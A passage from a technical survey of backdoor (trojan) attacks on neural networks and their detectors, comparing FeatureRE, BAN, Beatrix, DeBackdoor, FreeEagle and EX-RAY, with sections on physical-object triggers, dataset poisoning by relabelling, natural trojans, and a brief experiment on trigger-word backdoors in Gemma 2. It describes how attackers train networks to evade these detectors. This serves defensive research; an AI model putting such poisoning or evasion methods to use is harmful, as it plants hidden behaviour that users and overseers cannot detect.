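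A third detector, ULP, uses test patterns optimised on many clean and trojaned networks. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 1,000 networks from TrojAI's first round, reaching 95% training accuracy. It missed all three DFST networks they tested it on.

Both teams assumed an attacker who controls training. An attacker who can only add examples to a dataset has less influence over what the network learns, and may leave a simpler trigger that older detectors can find.

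Run-time checks also have trouble detecting warps. STRIP overlays other pictures on the input, which breaks up the warp, so the network's outputs vary as much as they would for a clean image. Heat maps of the kind Februus relies on also looked normal, because the trigger has no particular location.

### The hyperplane observation

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) moved the search from pixels to activations. This is not the Wang group that developed Neural Cleanse. The paper's method, FeatureRE, relies on the fact that a universal trojan works whatever else the picture shows. The activations that represent the trigger should therefore have nearly the same values in every triggered image, while the others vary with the picture.

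Suppose a layer has three activations, and the trojan responds when the third is 5. A triggered picture of a cat might produce (1, 7, 5) and one of a truck (6, 2, 5). All triggered images then lie on the plane where the third activation is 5, and clean images are scattered through the whole space. In general, the set is

H = { a : ma = mt }

where a is the list of activations, m marks those the trojan uses, and t gives their values. Wang, Mei and colleagues call this set a hyperplane. Strictly, it is one only if the trojan fixes a single activation, and fixing more gives a flat set with fewer dimensions.

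The researchers looked for this pattern in networks with six kinds of trojan, including patches, photo filters, warps and input-specific triggers. In each network, they identified the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the trojan and measured how strongly these responded. Most triggered images gave similar values, and clean images did not. They used triggered images to choose the neurons, which a defender could not do, so FeatureRE has to search for the hyperplane.

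### Searching for a transformation instead of a patch

FeatureRE divides the network at a late layer. The first part, A, turns an image into activations, and the second part, B, turns activations into an answer. The search adjusts two things together: a mask m over the activations, and a small neural network F that alters images. For a suspected target class y_t, it minimises

loss(y_t, B((1 − m)a + mt))

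where a = A(x) holds the activations of a clean image x, and t is the average of mA(F(x)) over the altered images. This is the Neural Cleanse formula applied to activations, but Neural Cleanse can choose any pattern, while t must come from images that F has produced. Otherwise the search could settle on activations that no real image causes, a problem that ABS also had to rule out.

Three limits guide the search:

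- **The image changes little.** The mean squared difference between F(x) and x is at most 0.15, after the usual rescaling of pixel values.
- **The marked activations barely vary.** Their standard deviation across the altered images is at most 0.25, which keeps these images close to one hyperplane.
- **The mask is small.** It covers at most 5% of the activations.

The search runs for up to 400 rounds. In each round, it takes a batch of clean images, adjusts F to reduce the loss and then adjusts m, adding a penalty whenever a candidate exceeds a limit. At the end, FeatureRE inserts t into the activations of clean images and flags the class if more than 80% of the images produce the target. This test doesn't use the altered images, so it can flag a network even if F is not a working trigger.

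The search needs about ten clean images per class, and accuracy drops sharply with fewer. Dividing the network at a later layer also improves accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 86.5% when the network was divided at the ninth convolutional layer to 94.8% at the last one, probably because later layers separate different features better.

The limit on image changes is an assumption about the trigger's form. For CIFAR-10, the limit of 0.15 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Redrawing an image in a sunset style could easily exceed that. Wang, Mei and colleagues cite DFST as an example of a trigger that older detectors cannot represent, but did not include it in their tests.

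### Detection rates for each form of trigger

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with ABS and other inversion methods. Two years later, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, tested FeatureRE against Neural Cleanse. The table shows how many of 20 trojaned networks each method flagged. All 20 are ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A dash means the team did not run the test.

| Trigger | ABS (Wang, Mei) | FeatureRE (Wang, Mei) | Neural Cleanse (Xu) | FeatureRE (Xu) |
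|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Blended noise | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 18 | – | – |
| Warping (WaNet) | 11 | 18 | 11 | 15 |
| Input-specific pattern | 3 | 19 | 0 | 15 |
| Reduced colours (Bpp) | – | – | 0 | 12 |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged, of 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Bpp reduces the number of colours so subtly that people hardly notice. Both teams found that FeatureRE was much better than the older methods at detecting input-specific patterns, and somewhat better at detecting warps. Its advantage over ABS is smaller on filters, because ABS has a search designed for filters.

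FeatureRE found all 20 patches in its developers' tests but only 14 of 20 in later tests by Xu and colleagues, where Neural Cleanse found all 20. Xu and colleagues say that FeatureRE's default settings did not work on their networks, even for patches, so they loosened its limits. The different settings may explain part of the gap.

FeatureRE can also repair a network by reversing the sign of the activations in its mask. In the developers' tests on filters, warps and input-specific patterns, this reduced the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.3%. When Xu and colleagues tried the repair, it reduced WaNet's success rate to 0.03%, but a patch trojan still succeeded 99.8% of the time. The mask evidently did not include the activations that mattered for the patch.

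### UNICORN, BTI-DBF and BAN

UNICORN (2023), from the same group as FeatureRE, looks for a reversible transformation from pixels to another space, such as activations or numerical colour values, and searches for a trigger there. The defender no longer has to choose the space in advance, but the transformation must still be able to reach one that suits the trigger. The extra freedom also makes false alarms more likely. Xu and colleagues found that UNICORN with its default settings flagged every network, including the clean ones, so they tightened its limits.

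BTI-DBF (2024) avoids a separate search for every target class. It first divides a network's late activations into those needed for correct answers and the rest, on the assumption that a trojan uses separate features. Then it trains a generator to alter images so that the first group stays the same and the second changes as much as possible. If g(x) is the list of activations and f_L the final classification step, the division minimises

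loss(y, f_L(m · g(x))) − loss(y, f_L((1 − m) · g(x)))

The selected activations should give the correct class y, and the remaining ones should not.

Xu and colleagues found a flaw in this objective. A mask that selects every activation makes the first loss small and leaves no activations for the second. The classifier can then only guess, which gives a loss of about ln 10 = 2.30 for ten classes. In one of their experiments, the mask selected 8,189 of 8,192 activations, and the second loss was 2.30. They fixed the flaw by adding a penalty on the mask's size.

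BAN, their own method, uses the corrected division and also looks for small changes to the network's weights, up to 30% on CIFAR-10, that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a clean network, these errors spread over many classes, but a trojaned network has a shortcut to one class, so the changes tend to make it misclassify images as that class. BAN then classifies the images using only the activations outside the mask, which strengthens the effect, and flags the network if the errors concentrate on one class.

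The next table gives results for these methods on the same kinds of network, again out of 20.

| Trigger | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF, corrected | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 18 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended noise | 19 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 20 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-specific pattern | 11 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Reduced colours (Bpp) | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

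Across three network designs, BAN was right 97% of the time, compared with 86% for the corrected version of BTI-DBF, 79% for UNICORN, 73% for FeatureRE and 61% for Neural Cleanse. BAN's developers ran all these tests and adjusted some of the competing methods, so the size of its lead is less certain than the finding that Neural Cleanse does poorly on input-specific triggers. BAN can name the target class but does not reconstruct a trigger, so it gives the defender less information.

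The methods also differ in speed. BAN took about 19 minutes on a network with 200 ImageNet classes. Xu and colleagues estimated that FeatureRE would need over 400 hours, while FeatureRE's developers reported two and a half hours for a 200-class network. They used the K-Arm method from TrojAI to concentrate on promising classes, which may explain much of the gap.

Xu and colleagues think the feature-space methods miss patches because a patch leaves weaker traces in the activations than a warp does. Their evidence is the loss from the activations outside the mask, which was 0.26 for a patch and 2.34 for WaNet. But the WaNet mask covered 7,401 of the 8,192 activations, and 2.34 is almost exactly the loss from guessing, so the loss could be high because few activations were left, the same flaw they found in BTI-DBF. Bpp is better evidence because its loss of 2.80 is well above the loss from guessing,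 so the remaining activations must have pushed the network towards wrong answers.

### Beatrix and correlations between activations

Beatrix, the run-time method that detected a composite trojan, is based on the idea that a network may classify a triggered picture of a truck as "bird" without producing the combination of activations it produces for pictures of actual birds.

A convolutional layer contains many channels, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at every position in the image. Beatrix multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the results. If v is the table of activations, with one row per channel, this gives the Gram matrix

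G = vvᵀ

Researchers also use this matrix in style transfer, because it captures textures without recording where things are.

If two channels have the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) at two positions, their entry in the matrix is 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. If both have the values (2, 0), the entry is 4. Each channel's average is 1 in both cases, so a detector that compares averages could not tell them apart. Beatrix repeats the calculation with the activations raised to higher powers, which gives strong activations more weight.

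The defender first calculates these entries for about 30 clean images of each class. For each entry, Beatrix sets a normal range around the median, using the same measure of spread as Neural Cleanse. It then adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside these ranges and flags the image if the total is too high. After many images have arrived, it can also identify the target class, because the images the network assigns to that class form two distinct groups.

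*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* compares Beatrix with STRIP on 4,000 images per dataset, half of them triggered. With input-specific triggers, Beatrix caught 99.8% of triggered traffic signs and 99.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, while STRIP caught 23.0% and 20.9%. STRIP caught 87% and 88% when the triggers were fixed patterns. When the trigger was a reflection spread over the whole picture, Beatrix caught 98.5% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones.

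Beatrix needs access to the network's activations, but it can work with few or contaminated reference images. It still identified the target class with eight clean images per class, or when up to 5 of the 30 supposedly clean images carried the trigger.

### Attacks on the separation of features

FeatureRE, BTI-DBF and Beatrix all rely on a measurable difference between a trojan's activations and ordinary ones. An attacker who controls training can try to remove that difference.

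Wang, Mei and colleagues attacked their own detection method, FeatureRE, by planting patch trojans while penalising the network for keeping trojan features independent of ordinary ones. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50% on an even mix of clean and trojaned networks. The penalty also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%. The researchers argue that these drops are unavoidable, because a network that mixes the two kinds of feature will also confuse them.

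The attack on Beatrix trained the network to give triggered images the same correlations as clean images of the target class. At the attack's strongest useful setting on CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught only 14.0% of triggered images at a 1% false alarm rate, but the network's clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, which any user would notice. A milder version is more worrying because a user who didn't know how accurate the network should be might accept its clean accuracy of 89.8%, about four points below that of the usual trojaned network. Its trigger worked 94.6% of the time, and Beatrix caught 51.7% of the triggered images.

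Xu and colleagues tested BAN on two attacks designed to make a trojan's features harder to separate from ordinary ones. Adap-Blend trains the network with random halves of a trigger and uses the whole trigger later. SSDT combines input-specific triggers with a source-specific trojan, so images of other classes give little sign of it. BAN withstood both attacks, and the researchers report that the other methods had difficulty separating SSDT's features from ordinary ones. But neither attack targets BAN's assumption that a trojaned network reacts unusually to disturbances in its weights. An attacker could try to train a network to react normally, and these tests don't show whether that would work.

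### Listing the families of triggers

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) keeps an explicit assumption about the trigger's form. The defender lists families of triggers, such as patches, blended patterns, filters and warps, and the method searches each family for a trigger that works. It needs only the network's outputs and a few clean images, and makes no assumption about activations.

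Without the weights, the defender can't calculate which way to adjust a candidate trigger. DeBackdoor instead uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the trigger and keeps those that make it work better. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that make it work less well, which helps it leave dead ends.

The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search, because a small improvement often changes no answers at all. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version, the average over b clean images of

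1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class, and λ controls the amount of smoothing. Suppose a change to the trigger raises δ from −0.8 to −0.1 on one image. The network still gives another answer, so the ordinary success rate doesn't move. With λ = 10, the smoothed value rises from 0.0003 to 0.27, and the search can tell that it is getting closer.

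Limiting the search to a suitable family of triggers makes it much smaller. WaNet changes nearly every pixel, but a coarse grid of displacements determines the entire warp. DeBackdoor tries grids from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 with two numbers per point, so it has to find only 18 to 72 numbers, whereas a small colour image has 3,072 values. Popovic and colleagues took the range of grid sizes from the WaNet paper, but a defender facing a new attack would not have that information.

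With this family included, DeBackdoor perfectly separated clean networks from WaNet networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (AUC 1.00). The best triggers it found had average smoothed success rates of at least 97.8% on trojaned networks and at most 48.1% on clean ones. It detected 96% to 100% of networks trojaned with universal photo filters, compared with 13% to 51% for Neural Cleanse and 21% to 73% for ABS.

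LIRA is an input-specific trojan in which a trained network adds faint noise to each image. DeBackdoor has no trigger family for such a network, so Popovic and colleagues used the one for blended patterns, with a stricter limit on strength. This also gave an AUC of 1.00 on all three datasets. The search found a single noise pattern that worked on many images, although the attacker had never used one. LIRA's training had apparently created this simpler trigger as well, much as ordinary poisoning did with WaNet.

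The perfect AUC means that some threshold separates the trojaned networks from the clean ones, but a defender would have to know which threshold to use. Popovic and colleagues normally flag a network when its smoothed success rate exceeds 95%. CIFAR-10 networks with LIRA averaged only 75.0% and clean networks averaged 15.8%, so separating them would require a lower threshold.

DeBackdoor may miss a trojan whose family is not on the list. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which needs an update for each new kind of attack. They did not test this by removing a family from the list. The closest evidence comes from AEVA and B3D, two detectors that also use only outputs but focus on patches. On WaNet, AEVA did about as well as guessing, and B3D beat guessing only on MNIST. Both detectors also search differently from DeBackdoor, so the missing family may not explain the whole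 failure. Having a related family on the list is sometimes enough to detect a trojan, as LIRA shows.

Style transfer is harder to include in a list of triggers to search for. A warp has a few dozen settings, but a whole neural network generates the sunset trigger in Cheng and colleagues' DFST attack. The tests of DeBackdoor, FeatureRE and BAN include nothing like it. Their results on filters, warps and input-specific patterns show that a feature-space search can find triggers that are neither small nor fixed in the image. However, FeatureRE still needs a small mask and steady values among the activations, and the attacker's training can affect both. Cheng and colleagues designed DFST's extra training to spread the trigger over more neurons and make each behave less unusually, which would probably make such a mask harder to find.

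## Ordinary objects as triggers, and flaws nobody planted

An attacker has to run an image through software to apply a sunset style or a warp. That is hard if pictures go straight from a camera to the network, as they might at a guarded door. An ordinary object needs no software, because the attacker can wear it or put it in the camera's view.

### Objects worn on the face

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) tested such triggers on face recognition. The researchers photographed ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects that anyone can buy. Of the 3,205 photographs, 2,670 showed one of the objects. To plant a trojan, the researchers labelled photographs showing one object as the target person and mixed them with clean photographs. The photographs with the object made up a quarter of the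 training set. The researchers adapted three existing face recognition networks using this data, and repeated the process with each volunteer as the target.

The table lists the attack success rate for each network, the share of trojaned networks that Neural Cleanse flagged, and the share of triggered photographs that STRIP caught. The researchers did not test the defences on earrings.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
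|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 10% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 0% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 0% | 39% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | – | – |

The earrings worked less well because people don't wear them on the face. Heat maps showed that the networks based their answers on the middle of the face, even when the trigger was an earring. When the researchers edited the images to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%.

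According to Wenger and colleagues, these trojans required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training set, far more than the roughly 50 of 600,000 photographs that Chen and colleagues altered. However, an attacker needs control over only part of the data. When Wenger's team poisoned photographs of only ten of the 75 people a network recognised, five of the six remaining triggers still worked at least 85% of the time. The attacker also does not need to photograph anyone wearing the object, because networks trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also responded to real ones.

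Neural Cleanse did best on the dot stickers, the objects most like an ordinary patch. It flagged none of the networks with tattoo triggers, which were also small, so size alone cannot explain its failures. A tattoo's position, angle and lighting change from one photograph to the next, so a fixed mask and pattern may fit it badly. A network with only ten classes also gives the outlier test few classes to compare.

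STRIP missed most of the triggered photographs because an object becomes hard to make out when another image is laid over it. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures instead search the training data for examples with unusual activations. Activation Clustering caught about half of the poisoned photographs but wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. Spectral Signatures caught just over 40%, and removing what it flagged and retraining the network lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Both methods rely on a trigger activating different neurons from clean images, but a bandana activates many of the same ones, probably because the network already has features for objects like it.

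### Triggers that are already in the dataset

Taking thousands of photographs is slow, and public datasets already contain many pictures of several objects together. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) wrote software to find objects in these datasets that could serve as triggers. In their example, if an attacker relabels every photograph of a table with a pencil on it from "table" to "chair", the network can learn to associate pencils with the label "chair".

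Changing labels is enough because the network learns whatever distinguishes the relabelled tables from the others. The tables themselves look alike, so the pencil is the most useful difference. With a patch trigger, the attacker has to edit the images to create that difference, but here the pencil is already in the photos.

Inspecting the images alone therefore reveals no tampering, because each is identical to its original, with no pasted square or faint pattern. The label is wrong, but a reviewer can notice that only by comparing it with the picture. Honest labelling mistakes are also common in large datasets, which makes a small number of deliberate ones harder to recognise.

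The software treats the dataset as a graph. Each kind of object is a point, and a line between two points shows how many photographs contain both objects. A useful trigger appears often and alongside many other objects, so the software looks for well-connected points. It then chooses classes that often appear with the trigger but seldom with each other. Otherwise, a network might link the wrong answer to another object in the picture.

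In Open Images, a large photo collection that lists the objects in each picture, the candidate triggers included wheels, jeans and chairs. In ImageNet they included jeans, chain-link fences and doormats. The researchers excluded triggers such as "human eye", which would activate the trojan by accident too often.

On Open Images, with 20% of the training data relabelled, the trojans succeeded 68% of the time on average. Accuracy on clean images was 72%, compared with 79% for networks without a trojan. Without the step that separates the classes from each other, accuracy fell to 58% and the success rate to 63%. A reviewer who checked a modest sample of the labels would notice so many errors. Casper and colleagues relabelled a far smaller share for triggers such as the fork, but those triggers worked less than half the time. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a reliable trigger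 and a dataset that passes inspection.

The four defences from the face recognition study did poorly again. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 16% of the networks, STRIP detected 4% of triggered images and Activation Clustering detected 10%. Spectral Signatures identified 65% of the poisoned examples, but retraining without the flagged examples lowered the attack success rate by only 4% on average, because enough poisoned pictures remained to teach the network the same rule.

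### FreeEagle: a search without any images

These defences all need clean images, training data or inputs with the trigger. A website that hosts other people's networks may have none of these, especially if a network does something private, such as diagnosing a rare disease. Fu and colleagues designed FreeEagle for this situation. It examines only the network's weights and assumes nothing about how the trigger looks.

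FreeEagle divides the network in two. The earlier layers extract features, and the later part, B, turns their activations into an answer. VGG-16 is divided at the eighth of its 16 layers. If the network has a trojan, B must give the trigger's features priority over those of other classes. Fu and colleagues expected this to leave B slightly biased towards the target class even when no trigger is present.

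To measure the bias without images, FreeEagle invents a typical set of activations for each class. For class c, it starts with random activations a and adjusts them to minimise

loss(c, B(a)) + λ‖a‖

The first term raises the probability that B assigns to class c, and the second keeps the activations small. FreeEagle does this twice for each class and averages the resulting activations. It then passes each class's average through B and records the probability B assigns to every other class. In a clean network, a wrong class might receive a probability of 0.00001. A trojan's target class might receive 0.01, which is far too low to change the predicted class.

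FreeEagle averages the probability that each class receives from the others and computes

score = (highest average − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. Suppose a network has five classes with averages of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12 thousandths. Then Q1 is 2, Q3 is 4 and the score is (12 − 4) / 2 = 4. If the highest average were 6, the score would be 1, which is about normal for a clean network that classifies colour images.

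An unusually low score is suspicious too. Some classes resemble each other without any trojan, so a clean network may favour "cat" for pictures of dogs. If a trojan adds a second favoured class, neither stands out. With averages of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 6, Q3 rises to 6 and the score drops to 0. FreeEagle therefore measures how far the score is from 1 in either direction.

Fu and colleagues compared FreeEagle with five other methods. DF-TND also works without data and searches for triggers starting from noise images. ANP checks whether small disturbances to a network's neurons cause an unusual loss of accuracy. The table shows the share of trojaned networks that each method detected, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. All rows are for ResNet-50 classifiers trained on 20 ImageNet classes, except the last, where the composite trojans were in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10.

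| Trigger | FreeEagle | DF-TND | STRIP | ANP | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, universal | 99% | 76% | 44% | 99% | 75% | 67% |
| Blended pattern, universal | 86% | 32% | 53% | 96% | 68% | 22% |
| Photo filter, universal | 99% | 90% | 14% | 74% | 23% | 73% |
| Patch, source-specific | 74% | 18% | 10% | 31% | 0% | 43% |
| Blended pattern, source-specific | 73% | 23% | 3% | 23% | 0% | 40% |
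| Photo filter, source-specific | 78% | 38% | 7% | 19% | 0% | 32% |
| Sheep in a meadow | 62% | 0% | 8% | 10% | 0% | 31% |
| Composite | 86% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 16% |

The sheep trojan made a network classify a sheep as a wolf if the sheep stood in a green meadow, and it worked 91% of the time. FreeEagle detected it less often than any other trojan in the table, but twice as often as the next best method did. The sheep trojan is source-specific, so it should be compared with the other source-specific trojans, which FreeEagle detected 73% to 78% of the time. FreeEagle's detection rate for patches fell by 25 points when the trojan became source-specific. For this detector, the number of classes a trigger works on seems to matter more than whether the trigger is a patch or a natural feature. The result for natural triggers is less certain because all of those networks used the same trigger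 and the same two classes.

Composite trojans show why it helps to examine the network itself rather than just the image. A picture that combines a car and a frog has no small trigger to reconstruct, but the network must still learn to give that combination priority over the ordinary answer, and FreeEagle looks for traces of that priority.

A defender who doesn't know what kind of trojan to expect needs a single threshold for all of them. Using one, FreeEagle detected 65% of all the trojaned networks in the study, with 4% false alarms. ANP came next at 33%. FreeEagle needs no images, but the researchers set the thresholds using 30% of their clean and trojaned networks, so a website that wanted to match these results would need reference networks. FreeEagle also works less well when there are few classes, since it depends on one class standing out from the rest.

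Fu and colleagues tried to evade their own detection method, FreeEagle, by training the feature extractor to give triggered images the same activations as the target class. The later layers can then assign those images to the target class without being biased toward it. When the trojan was confined to the first part of a traffic sign network, FreeEagle's detection rate fell from 99% to 44%, but the trigger worked only about 5% of the time. Allowing the trojan to occupy more layers made the trigger work better, but the later layers then showed the bias again.

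### Triggers in networks that nobody attacked

The word "natural" has two meanings in this field. Wenger and colleagues use it for ordinary objects that an attacker turns into triggers by relabelling photographs. A "natural trojan" is a weakness that a network learns from clean data, without any attacker, and that some change to the input exploits as a trigger would.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural trojans in 56 networks downloaded from public sources. A candidate counted only if the network was accurate on clean inputs, one rule for changing the input sent most examples of a class to the target class, and a person would still see the original class in the changed input. Because a computer can't easily check the last condition, they limited the size of the change instead.

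The rule could alter one region or the whole image. For a local change, the search adjusted a mask and a pattern, either of which could vary from picture to picture. For a global change, it converted the image into features, altered them slightly and converted the result back into an image. Different size limits allowed searches for counterparts to patches, blended patterns, warps and filters.

Every network had at least one natural trojan, and the search found 315 in total. Existing scanners found at most 65. In one ordinary ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a network that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

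The count of 315 would have been higher if the researchers had allowed larger changes. But the 0.9% patch is small enough not to depend on a generous limit. It works on nearly every picture and would satisfy most definitions of a trigger. Tao and colleagues conclude that such weaknesses come mainly from the make-up of the training data and, to a lesser extent, from the network's design and how it was trained.

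Such weaknesses are especially likely when two classes look alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) found a patch of 25 × 25 pixels that made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as "junco", another small bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. In TrojAI's August 2020 round, one clean network had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in the symbol at the centre. ABS reconstructed a "trigger" that resembled one of the symbols and reported a trojan, although the network needed that feature to tell the signs apart.

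### How often natural trojans misled the TrojAI teams

Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean training networks in that round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. The number of false alarms depended heavily on how large a trigger ABS could return. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so the search needed a high limit to find them all, but at a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS wrongly flagged over 400 of those clean networks. Raising the limit would not help ABS and Neural Cleanse with the composite trojans they miss, because a limit large enough to include half a picture lets the search find a trigger in almost any network.

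Reese and colleagues report a different measure for the whole programme, the share of clean networks that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified. Over twelve rounds, this was 126 of 1,730 networks, or about 7%. In the August 2020 round, it was only 2 of 72. The two estimates are compatible, because a scanner can find a natural trigger in a network that most of the finished detectors still classify correctly. By the time the teams submitted their best detectors, they had learned to discount many of these triggers.

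In some rounds, the misjudged networks had features in common. In February 2021, many had undergone the strongest available adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its input, even though TrojAI had introduced this training partly to suppress natural triggers. In a later round on text, half of the 36 misjudged networks had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. The analysts could not tell whether the reviews had created real weaknesses or the detectors were bad at handling networks trained on them.

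The analysts therefore tested the networks more directly, by optimising patches for clean and trojaned classifiers from the September 2022 round. They placed patches of three sizes either on the traffic sign or in the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, about as much as a planted polygon. To make the test realistic, they put the patches through the same image processing, including fog and rain, that TrojAI had used in training.

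In trojaned networks, some small patches worked more than 80% of the time, and most of these were the planted trojan. When a planted trigger affected the same source class as the patch, 73% of the patches led to the attacker's target class, and many looked like the original polygon. One patch on a sign had the same effect as a planted photo filter.

Once the analysts excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trojan, the results for clean and trojaned networks were similar. No remaining small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses exist but are less effective than planted trojans, and that they did not distort the programme's scores.

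That conclusion may not apply outside TrojAI. The programme's networks had defences against adversarial examples, and the analysts only looked for patches shaped like its own triggers. Tao and colleagues searched ordinary downloaded networks more freely and found a small patch that worked 93.8% of the time. A success rate above 80% was good evidence of a planted trojan in that TrojAI round, but the same rate would not be good evidence for a classifier downloaded from a public website.

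### Natural trojans without a patch

Context can also act as a trigger. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. If the soccer fields in its training data are mostly next to schools, it may classify a military base with a soccer field as a school. An army could build a soccer field on its base to cause this error, without changing the network or its training data.

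To look for such associations, the analysts trained a classifier on the Functional Map of the World, a dataset of over a million satellite images. They took pictures of one class at a time and compared the error rates for pictures with and without some property, such as heavy cloud. If the error rates are p and p′ in groups of n and n′ pictures, and p* is the rate for both groups together, the test is

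z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

For example, 100 errors in 500 pictures compared with 150 in 500 gives z = −3.65, which would rarely happen by chance. For military facilities, the analysts found scores of −14.3 for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning and −15.5 for a certain band of longitude. These scores are exaggerated because the analysts chose the time window and band that gave the most extreme results. A difference in error rates is also much weaker evidence than a working trigger. The network is more reliable on some pictures than on others, but that doesn't mean somebody could use the time of day to force a particular answer.

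There is less evidence for language models. Reese and colleagues describe a natural trojan in a language model as harmful behaviour triggered by an ordinary text pattern because of a bias or misleading correlation in the training data, but their experiments cover only planted trojans. In one, they compared a clean version of the language model Gemma 2 with two versions that had each learned to answer condescendingly when given a trigger word. Each trojaned model gave its own trigger word more attention (weight in processing the rest of the text) than the other two models did.

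This comparison used five prompts for each trigger, and the analysts knew which word to examine. Someone searching for natural trojans would have to start without knowing the word. For now, the clearest examples in text come from small classifiers, such as the one that responds to "tomatoes".

### Separating natural triggers from planted ones

Finding a working trigger shows that a network has a weakness, but not that anyone planted it. This matters less in tests like TrojAI's, where half the networks are trojaned, than it would in practice. FreeEagle, for example, detects 65% of trojaned networks overall and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones. If half of 10,000 networks have trojans, it flags 3,250 of those and 200 clean ones, so 94% of its warnings are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 have trojans, it flags 65 of those and 396 clean ones, so only 14% of its warnings are correct.

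Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY to remove such false alarms after another scanner has produced a candidate trigger. It checks whether the trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. For the hummingbird and the junco, those would include the beak, so a patch that looks like a junco's beak is probably natural.

EX-RAY first finds the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Copying these neurons' activations from pictures of juncos into pictures of hummingbirds must change the answer to "junco", and copying them the other way must change it to "hummingbird". It then finds the neurons that separate plain hummingbirds from hummingbirds with the candidate trigger. If m₁ and m₂ are the two sets, with a value from 0 to 1 for each neuron, their overlap is

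sum of min(m₁, m₂) / the smaller of sum(m₁) and sum(m₂)

Suppose a layer has four neurons and m₁ is (1, 1, 0, 0). A trigger with m₂ = (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) has an overlap of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and looks natural, while one with m₂ = (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) has an overlap of only 0.25 and looks planted. EX-RAY also tests whether each set of neurons can substitute for the other.

The researchers tested EX-RAY on the August 2020 networks, with ABS set to return many candidates. For polygons, false alarms fell from 218 to 19 out of 552 clean networks, but detections also fell, from 254 to 198 out of 276 trojans. For filters, false alarms fell from 293 to 32 and detections from 260 to 204. With Neural Cleanse, false alarms fell from 332 to 73 and detections from 180 to 127 out of 252. Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy improved more than that of ABS on polygons, but stayed lower.

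EX-RAY fails when two classes are so similar that almost any disturbance turns one into the other. The disturbance then need not resemble either class, so EX-RAY mistakes a natural flaw for a planted trigger. An attacker could exploit the opposite mistake, in which a planted trigger passes as natural, by choosing a trigger that already resembles the target class, such as a junco's beak. Theorists have argued that no method can separate planted triggers from natural features without assuming something about how they differ.

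### When it matters who made the flaw

Tao and colleagues argue that the distinction between planted and natural trojans is often unimportant. They compare natural trojans to ordinary software bugs, which attackers exploit whether or not a programmer intended them. Someone with a copy of the network and a few sample inputs can search for a natural trigger without poisoning anything. The researchers removed the weaknesses they studied by retraining networks on the triggers they had found, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. They suggest making this a routine part of training, so that developers don't have to determine where each flaw came from.

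This is a good reason to repair a network, but it doesn't settle whether to trust its supplier. Liu and colleagues say that users can keep a network with a natural trojan if they treat its answers with care, but should not use one with a planted trojan. They also argue that nobody should blame a developer for a trojan that exists because hummingbirds resemble juncos. If a scanner often flags natural trojans as planted, users will soon ignore its warnings, as they would with a virus scanner that flagged harmless files.

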